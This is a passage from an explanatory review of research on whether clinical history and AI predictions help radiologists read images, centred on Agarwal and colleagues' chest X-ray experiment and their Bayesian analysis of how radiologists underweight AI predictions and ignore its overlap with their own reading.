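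Knowing how a case turned out is an extreme form of expectation. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologic Decision Making Affected by Outcomes Knowledge* (2016) describes another experiment by Littlefair's group, in which 12 radiologists looked for lesions on 20 normal and 20 abnormal chest images. The researchers first told them only that the patients had been coughing for at least three weeks. Two weeks later, the radiologists unknowingly read the same images again. This time the researchers told them that the images had been reported as normal but that every patient was diagnosed with a lung tumour six months later.

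With this knowledge, specificity fell in the part of the lung the researchers were interested in and rose elsewhere. The radiologists did not get better or worse at telling which images were abnormal. Castillo and colleagues see the experiment as evidence that very specific information can help radiologists find the right location. The researchers themselves were more concerned about malpractice trials, in which an expert witness has to say whether another radiologist should have seen a tumour. A witness who already knows about the tumour can't easily judge how visible it was to someone who didn't. The case for a blind reading is strong in these trials, even if histories help in ordinary practice, because the court needs to know what a radiologist could have seen at the time.

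### Experiments that found no difference

Some researchers found neither a benefit nor a bias. In 1990, Cooperstein's group had five readers interpret 247 chest X-rays with and without a history. The history made the readers no better or worse at identifying lung nodules, pneumothorax (air around the lung) or interstitial disease, which affects the tissue between the air spaces. Reading with the history took about 6.5 seconds longer per case.

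This null result carries some weight because Cooperstein, Good and colleagues say they wanted to test history under conditions as close as possible to clinical practice (*Incorporation of a clinical history into the interpretation process*, 1990). Good and colleagues published another paper the same year that also found no difference in AUC on chest X-rays. The two papers share several authors and may well draw on the same large study, so it is safer to count them as one null result.

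The choice of findings probably matters. The readers had to say whether an abnormality was present, not what caused it, and Berbaum's group had already found that a tentative diagnosis did not help with simple nodules.

Von Kummer and colleagues reported another null result in 1996. Six readers looked for early signs of stroke on 45 CT scans, then read them again half an hour later knowing which side of the patient's body was weak. Knowing the weak side should have helped them choose which side of the brain to examine, but the results did not change significantly. However, the readers knew from the start that all the scans came from stroke patients, which was the most important part of the history.

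Clinical history can make radiologists agree less, even when their average accuracy stays about the same. In the cancer study by Schön and colleagues, accuracy in detecting cancer that had spread through the blood was 85% without clinical information and 86% with it. Agreement between the three radiologists fell from 0.41 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The radiologists may have given the information different weights, but with only three of them, the drop could also be due to chance.

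### Counting the history twice

A history can lead to a wrong conclusion even if it is true and the radiologist reads the image competently. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before anyone considers the history or the X-ray. The history has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the appearance of the X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two are independent, the odds are:

1/9 × 3 × 4 = 4/3, a probability of 57%

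Now suppose the radiologist reads the history first and, because of it, describes the X-ray as more suspicious than it looks. The report has already taken the history into account, so its strength is 3 × 4 = 12 instead of 4. The treating doctor assumes that the report describes only the image and adds the history again:

1/9 × 3 × 12 = 4, a probability of 80%

The patient's real chance of pneumonia is still 57%. The same mistake with a reassuring history makes disease seem less likely than it is. The table compares the history above with one that has a likelihood ratio of 1/3.

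| | Worrying history | Reassuring history |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 10% | 10% |
| After the history | 25% | 4% |
| After the history and the image | 57% | 13% |
| After counting the history again | 80% | 5% |

In the right-hand column, a doctor who would order another test at a 10% risk of pneumonia would wrongly decide against it. This resembles the false reassurance that worried Elmore's group.

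Double counting between the radiologist and the treating doctor is easier to prevent than double counting by the radiologist alone, because it depends on how the doctor interprets the report. If the radiologist writes that pneumonia is likely given the fever and cough, the doctor has some warning not to count those symptoms again, which would be missing if the report said only "probable pneumonia". Radiologists who read without the history avoid the problem, provided that someone adds the history properly afterwards.

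### A fairer comparison

Most experiments behind the favourable reviews compared a radiologist who had the history with one who did not. Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues (2006) argue that this comparison is unfair in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*. Irwig also co-wrote the 2004 review that found in favour of clinical information.

A radiologist who knows the history has more information, so their report should predict disease better even if they read the image no better, or even worse, than they would without the history. But the treating doctor has the history in either case and can combine it with a blind report. The important comparison for the patient is therefore between the accuracy of an informed reading combined with the history and that of a blind reading combined with the history.

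The two comparisons can differ greatly, as an extreme example shows. Suppose the history alone has an AUC of 0.80, and a blind reading of the image has an AUC of 0.70. A radiologist who ignores the image and bases the report only on the history then has an AUC of 0.80. Combining the history with the blind reading gives an AUC of about 0.84, if the two are independent and their scores follow bell curves of equal width.

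| | Radiologist reads blind | Radiologist copies the history |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the report alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| AUC of the report combined with the history | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The treating doctor would be worse off, because nobody had used the image. The usual experiment would not detect this, because it would measure only the first row, where the history improved accuracy by 0.10.

Irwig and colleagues applied the idea to women with breast symptoms who had both a mammogram and an ultrasound scan, treating the mammogram as the history. Boone and colleagues describe the data as 480 cases, half of them abnormal, interpreted by two experienced readers. The AUC of the ultrasound readings was 4.6% higher when the readers could see the mammogram, a statistically significant gain.

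The researchers then combined the mammogram result with each set of ultrasound readings, using simple decision rules and logistic regression. A simple rule might call a case positive if either test is positive. Logistic regression fits a weight to each result and adds the weighted results on the log-odds scale. The differences between blind and informed ultrasound readings became much smaller. Most of the apparent gain from informed reading had come from information in the mammogram, and a doctor could have added that information afterwards.

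This is only one data set, and a mammogram is not a clinical history. Still, the argument weakens many of the results that favour histories, especially where the history itself separates sick patients from healthy ones, as in the study of Spanish children with tuberculosis.

The argument is weaker against the fracture experiments. In the foot experiment, the pain mark gave little evidence of whether there was a fracture, but it showed the radiologist where to look. If a radiologist reading without the history misses a crack in the third metatarsal and reports a normal foot, the treating doctor can't identify the crack just by knowing where the patient has pain.

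There is also the practical objection that the fair comparison assumes someone combines the history and the report well, as logistic regression does. Treating doctors combine them by judgement, and may ignore a blind report that contradicts their suspicions or trust it too much. If radiologists are better at combining the two, it could make sense to give them the history even when a formula would do just as well with a blind reading.

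### Looking at the image first

Few critics want to withhold the history from radiologists entirely. Elmore's group said that it should always be available, particularly when a woman has a lump, because it helps the radiologist choose additional views. But they recommended forming an initial impression of the mammogram before reading the history. In 2002, the radiologist Thorne Griscom similarly urged colleagues to look at the images first. More recently, *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* suggests that radiologists consider judging the current scan before looking at earlier ones, and note in the report if an earlier scan conflicts with that judgement.

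The main evidence against reading the image before the history is an experiment on children's X-rays. *Influence of clinical history on perception of abnormalities in pediatric radiographs* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1994) reported that readers were more accurate when they received the history before viewing the X-ray than when they received it afterwards, a difference significant at the 1% level.

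This comparison comes close to the one Irwig and colleagues asked for, because the readers eventually had the same history and image in both orders. It favours the informed reading. However, the readers combined the evidence by judgement, and if they gave too little weight to a history they received late, a formula could have recovered some of the loss.

Looking at the image first also only partly protects against bias. In Leslie and colleagues' experiment, radiologists wrote their reports before seeing the requests, and the wrong requests still made some of the reports worse. Elmore's false histories changed the diagnoses of radiologists who had already read the same mammograms twice. If the radiologist records an early judgement, such changes are at least visible.

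A radiologist could look at the image, write down a judgement, read the history and then look again. The second look might catch cracks and faint shadows that the first missed, and the treating doctor would know which findings the radiologist made before reading the history and which after. Looking twice would also take longer, probably by much more than the 6.5 seconds that reading with a history added in Cooperstein's experiment. The extra time is easier to justify for a difficult chest X-ray than for a foot X-ray, because the location of the pain is the most useful thing a radiologist can know when reading a foot X-ray.

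## The experiment that varied clinical history and AI predictions together

The experiments described so far varied what radiologists knew about the patient, but none included an AI prediction. Agarwal and colleagues randomised both clinical history and AI predictions, so they could compare how much each helped the same radiologists and test whether a history helps more or less when the radiologist also has an AI prediction.

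In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 adults from Stanford University's hospitals. Each X-ray came alone, with the clinical history, with an AI prediction, or with both. The histories were real and contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and the laboratory results available when the doctor ordered the X-ray. Some of the notes contained very little information, but the average patient had about 34 laboratory results, six of them flagged as abnormal, so the radiologists usually had more information than a request form provides. None of the patients had an earlier X-ray for comparison.

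The AI predictions came from CheXpert, the 2019 Stanford network that uses only the image. Its training data included none of the experiment's X-rays.

For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider labeled from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". They also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings that the researchers chose in advance: airspace opacity (the pale patch in the earlier pneumonia example) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the middle of the chest).

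### Three designs

Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so giving each condition to a separate group would have required a very large number of them to detect anything but a huge effect, and they are expensive to hire. Agarwal and colleagues instead had every radiologist work both with and without clinical history, and both with and without AI predictions, using three designs with different weaknesses.

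| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 159 | 60 patients once, 15 in each condition | No radiologist reads the same patient with and without AI |
| Repeats after a gap | 33 | 60 patients four times, once in each condition | Radiologists may remember a patient |
| AI second | 35 | 50 patients twice, first without the AI prediction and then with it | A gain could come from the second look |

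The no-repeats design is the cleanest test of the average effects because no radiologist reads the same patient twice, so memory of an earlier reading can't affect the results. It can't show how a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient changes when an AI prediction appears, so the researchers also needed the other two designs.

In the design with a gap, radiologists waited at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, which is shorter than the four weeks the FDA recommends. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists' assessments moved towards an AI prediction that was on the screen, but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session, so they had apparently forgotten the old predictions. This doesn't prove that they had also forgotten the histories, which may be easier to remember than a list of percentages.

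### The radiologists and their training

The researchers recruited participants for two of the designs from teleradiology companies, whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. The design with a gap required participants to stay for months, so for that one they recruited staff radiologists from VinMec, a hospital group in Vietnam. All of the participants routinely read images of US patients, though only about 14% of them were based in the United States. About 60% had used radiology AI tools before.

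Before starting, the radiologists watched a video and read about how Stanford researchers had developed the AI and how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research. They saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions. They also had to pass a quiz with questions such as whether the AI used the clinical history (it did not) and what a prediction of 80% meant. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. If they used the AI badly, it was probably not because they misunderstood what it was or dismissed it from the start.

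The researchers paid the teleradiology companies between $7.50 and $13 per case. Some radiologists, chosen at random, could also win $120, and their chance of winning was higher the closer their probabilities were to the expert panel's answers. The bonus made no significant difference to accuracy. It also seems unlikely that the participants weren't trying, because they did about as well as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. Both groups disagreed with the diagnostic standard on the two main findings about 19% of the time.

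### Average effects

The main measure is the deviation from the diagnostic standard. If a radiologist gives a finding a probability of 80%, the deviation is 0.2 when the finding is present according to the standard and 0.8 when it is absent. The table shows the average deviation in each of the four conditions, calculated from the effects that Agarwal and colleagues report.

| Condition | Average deviation from the diagnostic standard |
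|---|---|
| Image only | 0.226 |
| Image and clinical history | 0.217 |
| Image and AI prediction | 0.229 |
| Image, clinical history and AI prediction | 0.221 |

Clinical history reduced the deviation by 0.009, or 4%, with a standard error of 0.004. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.017, so the true benefit could be almost zero or nearly twice the estimate. AI predictions increased the deviation by 0.003, with the same standard error. This result is consistent with no effect, and an average improvement of more than about 2% is unlikely.

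The researchers detected no interaction between clinical history and AI predictions, so the history seemed to help about as much with an AI prediction as without one. But the interaction's standard error was 0.005, too large to rule out that AI predictions cancelled the benefit of the history or doubled it.

These results have changed little since June 2023, when Agarwal and colleagues reported that, among 180 radiologists, clinical history reduced the deviation by 0.011 and AI predictions increased it by 0.002. The researchers have since added 47 radiologists, all in the no-repeats design.

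The benefit of the history was small compared with the gains in many of the older experiments. This is partly to be expected, because the histories were real and the main question was whether something was there, not what had caused it. But the history did not help noticeably more when the researchers included narrower findings such as pneumonia and oedema. Across all the findings that had AI predictions, it reduced the deviation by 0.002 from 0.085, or about 2%. This is a weak test of whether histories help identify causes, because it mixes pneumonia with findings such as fractures, and the experts rarely judged any of them to be present.

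The result for AI predictions is more surprising because the AI had an AUC of 0.85 on the two main findings, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. It outperformed 89% of radiologists on atelectasis but only 42% on oedema.

The radiologists took the AI predictions into account. AI assistance reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. It also added about six seconds to a reading that otherwise took two and a half minutes, while the clinical history added about eight. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its assistance did not make them more accurate on average.

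### When the AI helped and when it did harm

The average combines effects in opposite directions. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by the AI's prediction. When the AI gave a finding less than a 20% chance, seeing the prediction brought radiologists closer to the standard. When the chance was between 20% and 60%, seeing the prediction moved them further away, and their follow-up recommendations also became less accurate.

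Suppose AI assistance reduces the deviation by 0.02 in 60% of cases and increases it by 0.03 in the other 40%. The gain and the loss each average 0.012 over all cases, so the average effect is zero even though the AI has changed the quality of every reading.

The radiologists' answers suggest how the harm came about. On average, they lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and raised them when it gave between 20% and 60%. The researchers estimate that in the second case, a radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would on average have lowered the probability. For example, a radiologist might give a patient with healthy lungs a 10% chance of an opacity, then raise it to 20% because the AI gives 40%. The deviation would double from 0.10 to 0.20.

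The effect of AI assistance is less clear when the AI is confident that a finding is present. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that assistance helped when the prediction was close to either zero or one. The 2026 version makes this claim only for predictions close to zero. Some improvement appeared for predictions between 60% and 80%, but it was not statistically significant, and few cases had a prediction above 80%.

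Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings to study the effect of the AI's errors. The further the AI's prediction was from the correct answer, the less radiologists gained from seeing it. This was true for all findings pooled and for about half of them individually. Radiologists evidently could not reliably tell which predictions to disregard.

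### Unsure and confident radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by the probability the radiologist had given without AI assistance. AI assistance improved radiologists' assessments when they had been unsure, and worsened them when they had been confident that the finding was absent. This seems plausible, since changing an assessment that is already correct can only make it worse.

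However, some of this pattern would probably appear even if the AI prediction were left blank, because radiologists don't always give the same answer when they reread an image. Suppose a radiologist's answers for a healthy patient vary between 5% and 25%, averaging 15%. If the unaided answer happens to be 5%, the next one will average 15% and the AI will seem to have made the reading worse, whereas if the unaided answer happens to be 25%, the AI will seem to have made it better. This effect, called regression to the mean, arises because the researchers used the same unaided readings both to sort the cases and to measure the AI's effect.

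Yu and colleagues showed how strong the illusion can be in these data. When they used the same patients to measure a radiologist's unaided error and the gain from AI assistance, less accurate radiologists seemed to gain more from the AI, by about a third of a point for each extra point of unaided error. When they used different patients for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

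Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with different designs, standards and calibrations, but none of these checks removes the problem. The evidence that AI helps unsure radiologists and harms confident ones is therefore weaker than the evidence about the AI's own confidence. The AI gives the same prediction for an image every time, so sorting cases by its predictions does not create the same illusion.

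### Differences between radiologists

The researchers published their data as Collab-CXR, so others can score the readings differently. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used 314,400 probabilities from all 227 radiologists, covering 15 findings. Martin counted a probability as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. By this measure, accuracy was 90.09% without AI assistance and 90.61% with it.

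This gain of about half a percentage point, or roughly one fewer error in every 190 answers, does not contradict the main result. It covers many findings that are usually absent, so a reader who called every finding absent would be right more than 90% of the time. Martin also included the design in which radiologists saw the AI prediction on their second look at each patient, so some of the gain may come from looking twice.

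About half of the radiologists (48%) did better on the two main findings with AI assistance, and the rest did the same or worse. Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging, earlier use of AI tools and accuracy without the AI did not predict which radiologists benefited.

Martin found a clearer pattern by also considering how well radiologists judged their own accuracy. A radiologist who is 80% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of ten points. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than others with similar gaps, and radiologists with smaller gaps gained more than others with similar accuracy. The second result makes sense because radiologists who know when their own reading is unreliable can better decide when to defer to the AI.

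Martin measured these traits on patients other than the one being scored, which reduces the problem of regression to the mean. But the result is fairly fragile. Neither relationship was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists, and the relationship with calibration also lost significance when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration.

### What the deviation measures

Deviation from the diagnostic standard is easy to understand, but it can favor someone who never reports a finding. The experts judged the two main findings to be present in only 14.7% of cases, so someone who set every slider to zero without looking at an X-ray would have an average deviation of 0.147. That is much better than the radiologists' 0.226, even though this person would miss every finding.

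The measure can also worsen when a radiologist's probabilities become more accurate. Suppose 100 patients look alike and 30 of them have an opacity. A radiologist first gives each patient a 10% chance of having one, then sees an AI prediction and correctly raises this to 30%. The table compares the deviation with the squared error, which is the deviation multiplied by itself.

| Probability given | Average deviation | Average squared error |
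|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 30% (correct) | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The squared error falls, as it should, but the deviation rises. The researchers awarded the $120 bonus based on squared error, so radiologists eligible for it had a reason to give honest probabilities, even though these would score badly in the main analysis.

This matters most for the finding that uncertain AI predictions do harm, because in these cases a sensible radiologist might end up with a middling probability. One of Agarwal and colleagues' two answers is that follow-up recommendations got worse as well as probabilities. This is only a partial answer, because the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, and should therefore recommend follow-up whenever the probability is above about one-third. Recommending follow-up at 40% is reasonable, even though it will count as a mistake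 more often than not.

Their other, better answer was to estimate how a radiologist who used the AI prediction correctly would have scored on the same cases. The deviation would have fallen even where the AI was uncertain. The measure could in principle have hidden a benefit, but by this estimate it did not.

The same property raises doubts about the benefit of the history. Because most findings were absent, almost anything that makes radiologists move their sliders down will reduce the average deviation. Lowering every probability by 1.3 percentage points would reduce it by 0.009, which is the entire estimated effect. That change wouldn't help anyone tell sick patients from healthy ones.

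As a check, the researchers recalibrated each radiologist's answers, replacing each probability with an estimate of how often the finding was present when that radiologist gave that answer. For example, if findings were present in only 10% of the cases a radiologist rated at 30%, the 30% became 10%. After this correction, clinical history reduced the deviation by only 0.002, with a standard error of 0.003.

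The experiment does not firmly show that the history helped radiologists distinguish patients with a finding from those without it, but it does not rule out a benefit either, since the confidence interval includes one of nearly 0.008. Even if the history only lowered radiologists' probability estimates to a more realistic level, that would be useful to the treating doctor, who has to act on them.

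### The experts had seen the history

A more basic difficulty is that the correct answers came from five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years of experience, who read all 324 cases with both the X-ray and the clinical history. The researchers averaged the radiologists' probabilities for each finding and counted it as present if the average was above 50%.

Therefore, only participants who see the history have the same information as the experts who set the answers. If a history of fever and cough leads everyone who reads it to see an opacity that isn't there, the experts will call it present, the participants with the history will agree, and the participants without the history will be marked wrong. The history would appear to improve accuracy even though it had caused the error.

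Agarwal and colleagues tested their results against several other standards. Two replace the experts with the participants, scoring each radiologist against the average of the others. The table shows the effects of the history and AI predictions under each standard, with standard errors in brackets. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Diagnostic standard | Image-only average | Clinical history | AI prediction |
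|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (main result) | 0.226 | −0.009 (0.004) | +0.003 (0.004) |
| Experts, counting a finding as present above 30% | 0.250 | −0.011 (0.004) | −0.001 (0.004) |
| Experts' average probability, without a cut-off | 0.183 | −0.007 (0.003) | −0.006 (0.003) |
| Experts, clear cases only | 0.138 | −0.004 (0.004) | +0.007 (0.004) |
| Other participants, reading with the history | 0.214 | −0.014 (0.004) | +0.008 (0.004) |
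| Other participants, reading the image only | 0.208 | +0.003 (0.004) | +0.019 (0.004) |

The last two rows matter most for judging the effect of clinical history. The history seemed to help by 0.014 when the people who set the standard also had it, but not when they had only the image. The participants' readings were the same in both rows, so the difference of 0.017, nearly twice the main effect, comes entirely from what the standard-setters knew.

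The history may still be useful, because the image-only standard is biased against readings that use it. If a history correctly leads a radiologist to report something that most people would miss on the image, that standard counts the report as an error. The other standard favours readings with the history, so the true effect may well lie between the two. The experiment shows that the history moves radiologists closer to the opinion of experts who have read the same history. Whether it also moves them closer to the correct diagnosis depends on how accurate those experts are.

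Another result suggests some caution. The participants' combined answers matched the experts' in 88.9% of cases when they had the history and 89.2% when they had only the image. If the history supplied important facts that the image lacked, one would expect the group that had it to agree with the experts more often. The history may mainly make individual readings less variable, which averaging over many radiologists also does. But this comparison considers only whether the average was above 50%, so it would miss improvements too small to move the average across that threshold.

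The benefit also shrank to 0.004 in the clear cases, where the experts' average was significantly different from 50%. About 30% of cases were doubtful by this test. A history should help most in these cases, but the experts' answer is also least trustworthy there, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations for the drop.

### How the standard affects the results for AI

The lack of an average benefit from AI predictions depends less on the choice of standard than the benefit from clinical history does. AI assistance produced an improvement at the edge of statistical significance under only one standard in the table, the one that uses the experts' average probability without a cut-off. Under that standard, a radiologist who gives 30% when the experts' average is 30% has a deviation of zero, so intermediate answers are no longer penalized for being intermediate. This is some evidence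 that the main measure slightly understates the effect of AI assistance.

When judged against the participants' image-only readings, radiologists clearly performed worse with AI assistance. As with the clinical history, the likely reason is that any outside information, right or wrong, moves a radiologist's assessment away from what others see in the image alone.

The finding that the AI outperformed most radiologists is less secure. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by the experts' standard, but only 61% in the clear cases. Judged by the other participants' answers, it was more accurate than 43% with the history and 48% without it. Agarwal and colleagues describe the AI's advantage as stable under most of the alternatives, which is fair for the standards based on the experts. But the claim that most radiologists would do better by copying the AI depends on accepting the experts'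 answers over the participants'.

The experts' and participants' judgments differed systematically. The experts judged the two main findings to be present in 14.7% of cases, and the participants in 11.0%. The experts called the X-ray abnormal overall in 19% of cases, and the participants in 51%. That gap is so large that the two groups probably defined "abnormal" differently. A participant could therefore score badly because of a different definition, without having missed anything on the image.

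### Why there was no better standard

Agarwal and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with their standard. They do not claim to have measured it against the truth, and they give reasons for not using a firmer standard.

Many chest findings have no definitive test. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart only with imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Where a test exists, doctors order it selectively, often because a radiologist has reported something suspicious. If a radiologist calls an X-ray clear, the patient may never have the CT scan that would have revealed a tumour, and the hospital's records will contain no sign of the mistake. A standard built from follow-up tests would therefore cover mainly the patients whom radiologists had already worried about, whereas the expert panel read every case.

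The researchers also argue that patients would probably benefit if readings moved closer to the shared opinion of several experienced specialists. The FDA often relies on similar panels when it evaluates medical AI. Wallsten and Diederich showed in 2001 that the average of several experts' probabilities can be highly informative even if the experts differ in skill and their errors are correlated, as long as the experts are not systematically biased. The researchers therefore averaged the probabilities before applying the cut-off, instead of letting the experts vote.

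The defence is reasonable for the comparison between readings with and without AI predictions, because the experts never saw the AI's output and had no reason to lean towards it. It is weaker for the clinical history, because averaging removes errors that differ between experts but not an error that all five make from reading the same note. Critics of clinical history dispute the condition that experts do not lean to one side, and the bronchiolitis experiment by Norman and colleagues gives them some support.

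Some older studies avoided this problem by using a firmer standard where one exists, as Mullins and colleagues did for stroke. These studies make it more believable that real histories help, but they don't make it more believable that the benefit on chest X-rays is 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether a treating doctor would do just as well by taking an image-only reading and then adding the history, so even a perfect standard would not resolve the objection that Irwig and colleagues raised in 2006.

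## How radiologists weigh AI predictions against their own reading

On average, AI predictions did not help the radiologists in this experiment, and predictions between 20% and 60% made their readings worse. That should not happen to someone who knows how informative a prediction is and combines it correctly with what they already know. To find the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reasoner who has the same reading of the X-ray and the same AI prediction but applies Bayes' rule with correct beliefs about both.

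### The updating model

The comparison uses log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The radiologist's own reading supplies the starting log-odds, which already reflect the X-ray, how common the finding is and any clinical history. The AI prediction then adds its log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The model lets the radiologist give each part its own weight:

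reported log-odds = b × (AI log-likelihood ratio) + d × (own log-odds)

David Grether, an economist, used an equation of this form in 1980 to describe how people depart from Bayes' rule.

An ideal reasoner gives the radiologist's own reading and the AI prediction a weight of 1 each, and uses the correct likelihood ratio for the prediction. This ratio compares how likely the prediction is in patients with and without the finding, among patients whose X-rays the radiologist would read the same way, so it measures only what the AI adds to the radiologist's reading.

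Automation neglect means giving the AI prediction less weight (b) than one's own reading (d). Automation bias is the opposite, with b greater than d. Both terms depend on how the two weights compare with each other, not with 1. A radiologist with both weights at 0.6 shows neither, but still underweights all the evidence and gives a probability too close to 50%.

Signal dependence neglect means treating the AI prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, although both come from the same image. The radiologist then uses the prediction's likelihood ratio for patients in general, rather than one that accounts for their own reading. This can happen whatever weights the radiologist uses. A treating doctor who counts a patient's cough twice makes a similar mistake.

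### Why too little weight does no harm by itself

Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect (giving the AI prediction too little weight) cannot by itself make AI assistance harmful, as long as radiologists give their own reading the correct weight (d = 1). A radiologist who underweights the AI prediction still adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but by too little.

Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up whenever the probability of a finding is above one-third. Their own reading gives 20%, and the AI adds a log-likelihood ratio of 1, so the ideal estimate is 40% and the patient should have follow-up. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight b of 0.8, they reach 36% and correctly recommend follow-up. If b is 0.5, they reach only 29% and don't recommend it, the same decision they would have made without the AI. As long as b is between 0 and 1, this radiologist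 will never change a decision that the ideal reasoner would have kept.

Giving the AI too much weight can lead a radiologist to order an unnecessary test. If the AI adds only 0.5, the ideal estimate is 29%, which is below the cut-off. A radiologist who weights the AI at b = 2 would estimate 40% and order the test.

The guarantee fails if d is not 1. A radiologist with a d of 0.88 moves their estimate towards 50% whenever they see an AI prediction, even if the prediction adds no information. An estimate of 32% then becomes 34%, just enough to cross the cut-off.

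### Why ignoring the overlap can do harm

When radiologists neglect signal dependence, AI assistance can make their decisions worse at any positive values of b and d, because they may revise their assessment in the wrong direction.

In an invented case, 15% of patients have an opacity. From their own reading, the radiologist estimates a 20% probability of an opacity for one patient, while a well-calibrated AI predicts 40%. Among patients in general, the AI predicts 40% nearly four times as often when there is an opacity as when there isn't (a log-likelihood ratio of +1.33), so the prediction alone is clearly a reason for concern.

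But this radiologist needs to know whether 40% is high or low for an X-ray that they would rate at 20%. Perhaps such X-rays usually show a faint shadow that leads the AI to predict 50% or more. A prediction of 40% is then mild evidence against an opacity. Suppose the AI predicts about 40% for 9 in 100 of these patients who have an opacity and 11 in 100 of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 9/11, and its natural logarithm is about −0.2.

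The table shows the answer the radiologist would reach with each ratio, first with ideal weights and then with the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated for the radiologists in the experiment.

| | Ideal weights (b = d = 1) | Estimated weights (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for the overlap (−0.2) | 17% | 22% |
| Ignoring the overlap (+1.33) | 49% | 29% |

The typical radiologist in the experiment would be in the bottom right-hand corner. Their log-odds would be 0.26 × 1.33 + 0.88 × (−1.39), or about −0.87, so they would raise their estimate from 20% to 29% when they should have lowered it to 17%.

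The two mistakes partly cancel out in this case. A radiologist who ignored the overlap but gave the AI its full weight would report 49%, which is much further from the right answer. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some readings worse, unless they also learned to account for the overlap.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that an informative AI prediction can make decisions worse when people misjudge how much it overlaps with their own information.

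### How the researchers estimated the weights

The estimates require readings of the same patient by the same radiologist with and without AI assistance, so they come from the two designs that included both kinds of reading. The 68 radiologists in these designs provided 11,420 pairs of readings for the two main findings.

The radiologist's own log-odds come from their reading without the AI. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the researchers counted any probability below 5% as 5% and any above 95% as 95%. A change from 1% to 4% therefore doesn't show up in the model, which matters because most findings were absent and many answers were low.

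The AI's log-likelihood ratio is harder to obtain. For a radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI prediction and their own reading, it depends only on how common the finding is at each level of the AI prediction, compared with how common it is overall. For a radiologist who accounts for the overlap, the researchers needed the probability of the finding given both the AI prediction and the radiologist's reading. They estimated this probability with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. Each patient's estimate came from trees that had not been trained on that patient. The researchers then subtracted the radiologist's own log-odds from the log-odds of the estimate to get what the AI adds.

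This works only if the radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything that their reading of the image has in common with the AI's. If a radiologist noticed something on the X-ray that did not affect how they set any of the sliders, the estimate of what the AI added could be wrong.

Radiologists also don't give the same answer every time, so a reading made without the AI only roughly indicates what the same radiologist thought on another occasion. This noise would make d look too small if it weren't corrected. The researchers corrected for it by using other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray, which reflect the same image but not the same random variation. They chose b and d to make the model's errors as unrelated as possible to those readings and to the AI prediction. The J-statistic measures how strongly the errors are still related to them, so a lower value means a better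 fit.

| What the radiologist allows for | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap with the AI | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Overlap on the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Overlap on all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fits much better than the other two, and formal tests reject both in its favour. A different estimation method also favoured that version and gave the same weights for it. In all three versions, b is well below d, so the evidence for automation neglect does not depend on which one is right.

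The explanation that radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading fits better than the explanation that they only underweight the AI, mainly because they raised their probabilities when the AI gave a finding a 20% to 60% chance. Most of these predictions are above the average frequency of the findings, so someone who ignores the overlap will treat them as evidence that the finding is present. A radiologist who only underweights the AI would have lowered their probabilities, as the ideal reasoner would.

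### Observed and ideal effects

Agarwal and colleagues also divided the readings into three groups by how ignoring the overlap should affect them. In the first group, radiologists who ignore the overlap still get the direction of the AI's evidence right and don't overestimate its strength, so AI assistance should help. In the second, they get the direction right but overestimate the strength, so assistance could help or harm. In the third, they get the direction wrong, so assistance should do harm. The table shows how AI assistance changed the average deviation from the diagnostic standard. Negative numbers are improvements, and the bottom row weights each group by its size.

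| Expected effect of AI assistance | Share of readings | Observed change | Ideal reasoner | Model that ignores the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.018 |
| Either way | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | +0.001 |
| Harms | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | +0.023 |
| All readings | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 | +0.001 |

The model correctly predicts the direction of each observed change. A radiologist who only underweighted the AI would have improved in all three groups, including by 0.060 in the group where the real radiologists got worse. However, the model gets the sizes wrong, predicting less than a fifth of the improvement in the first row.

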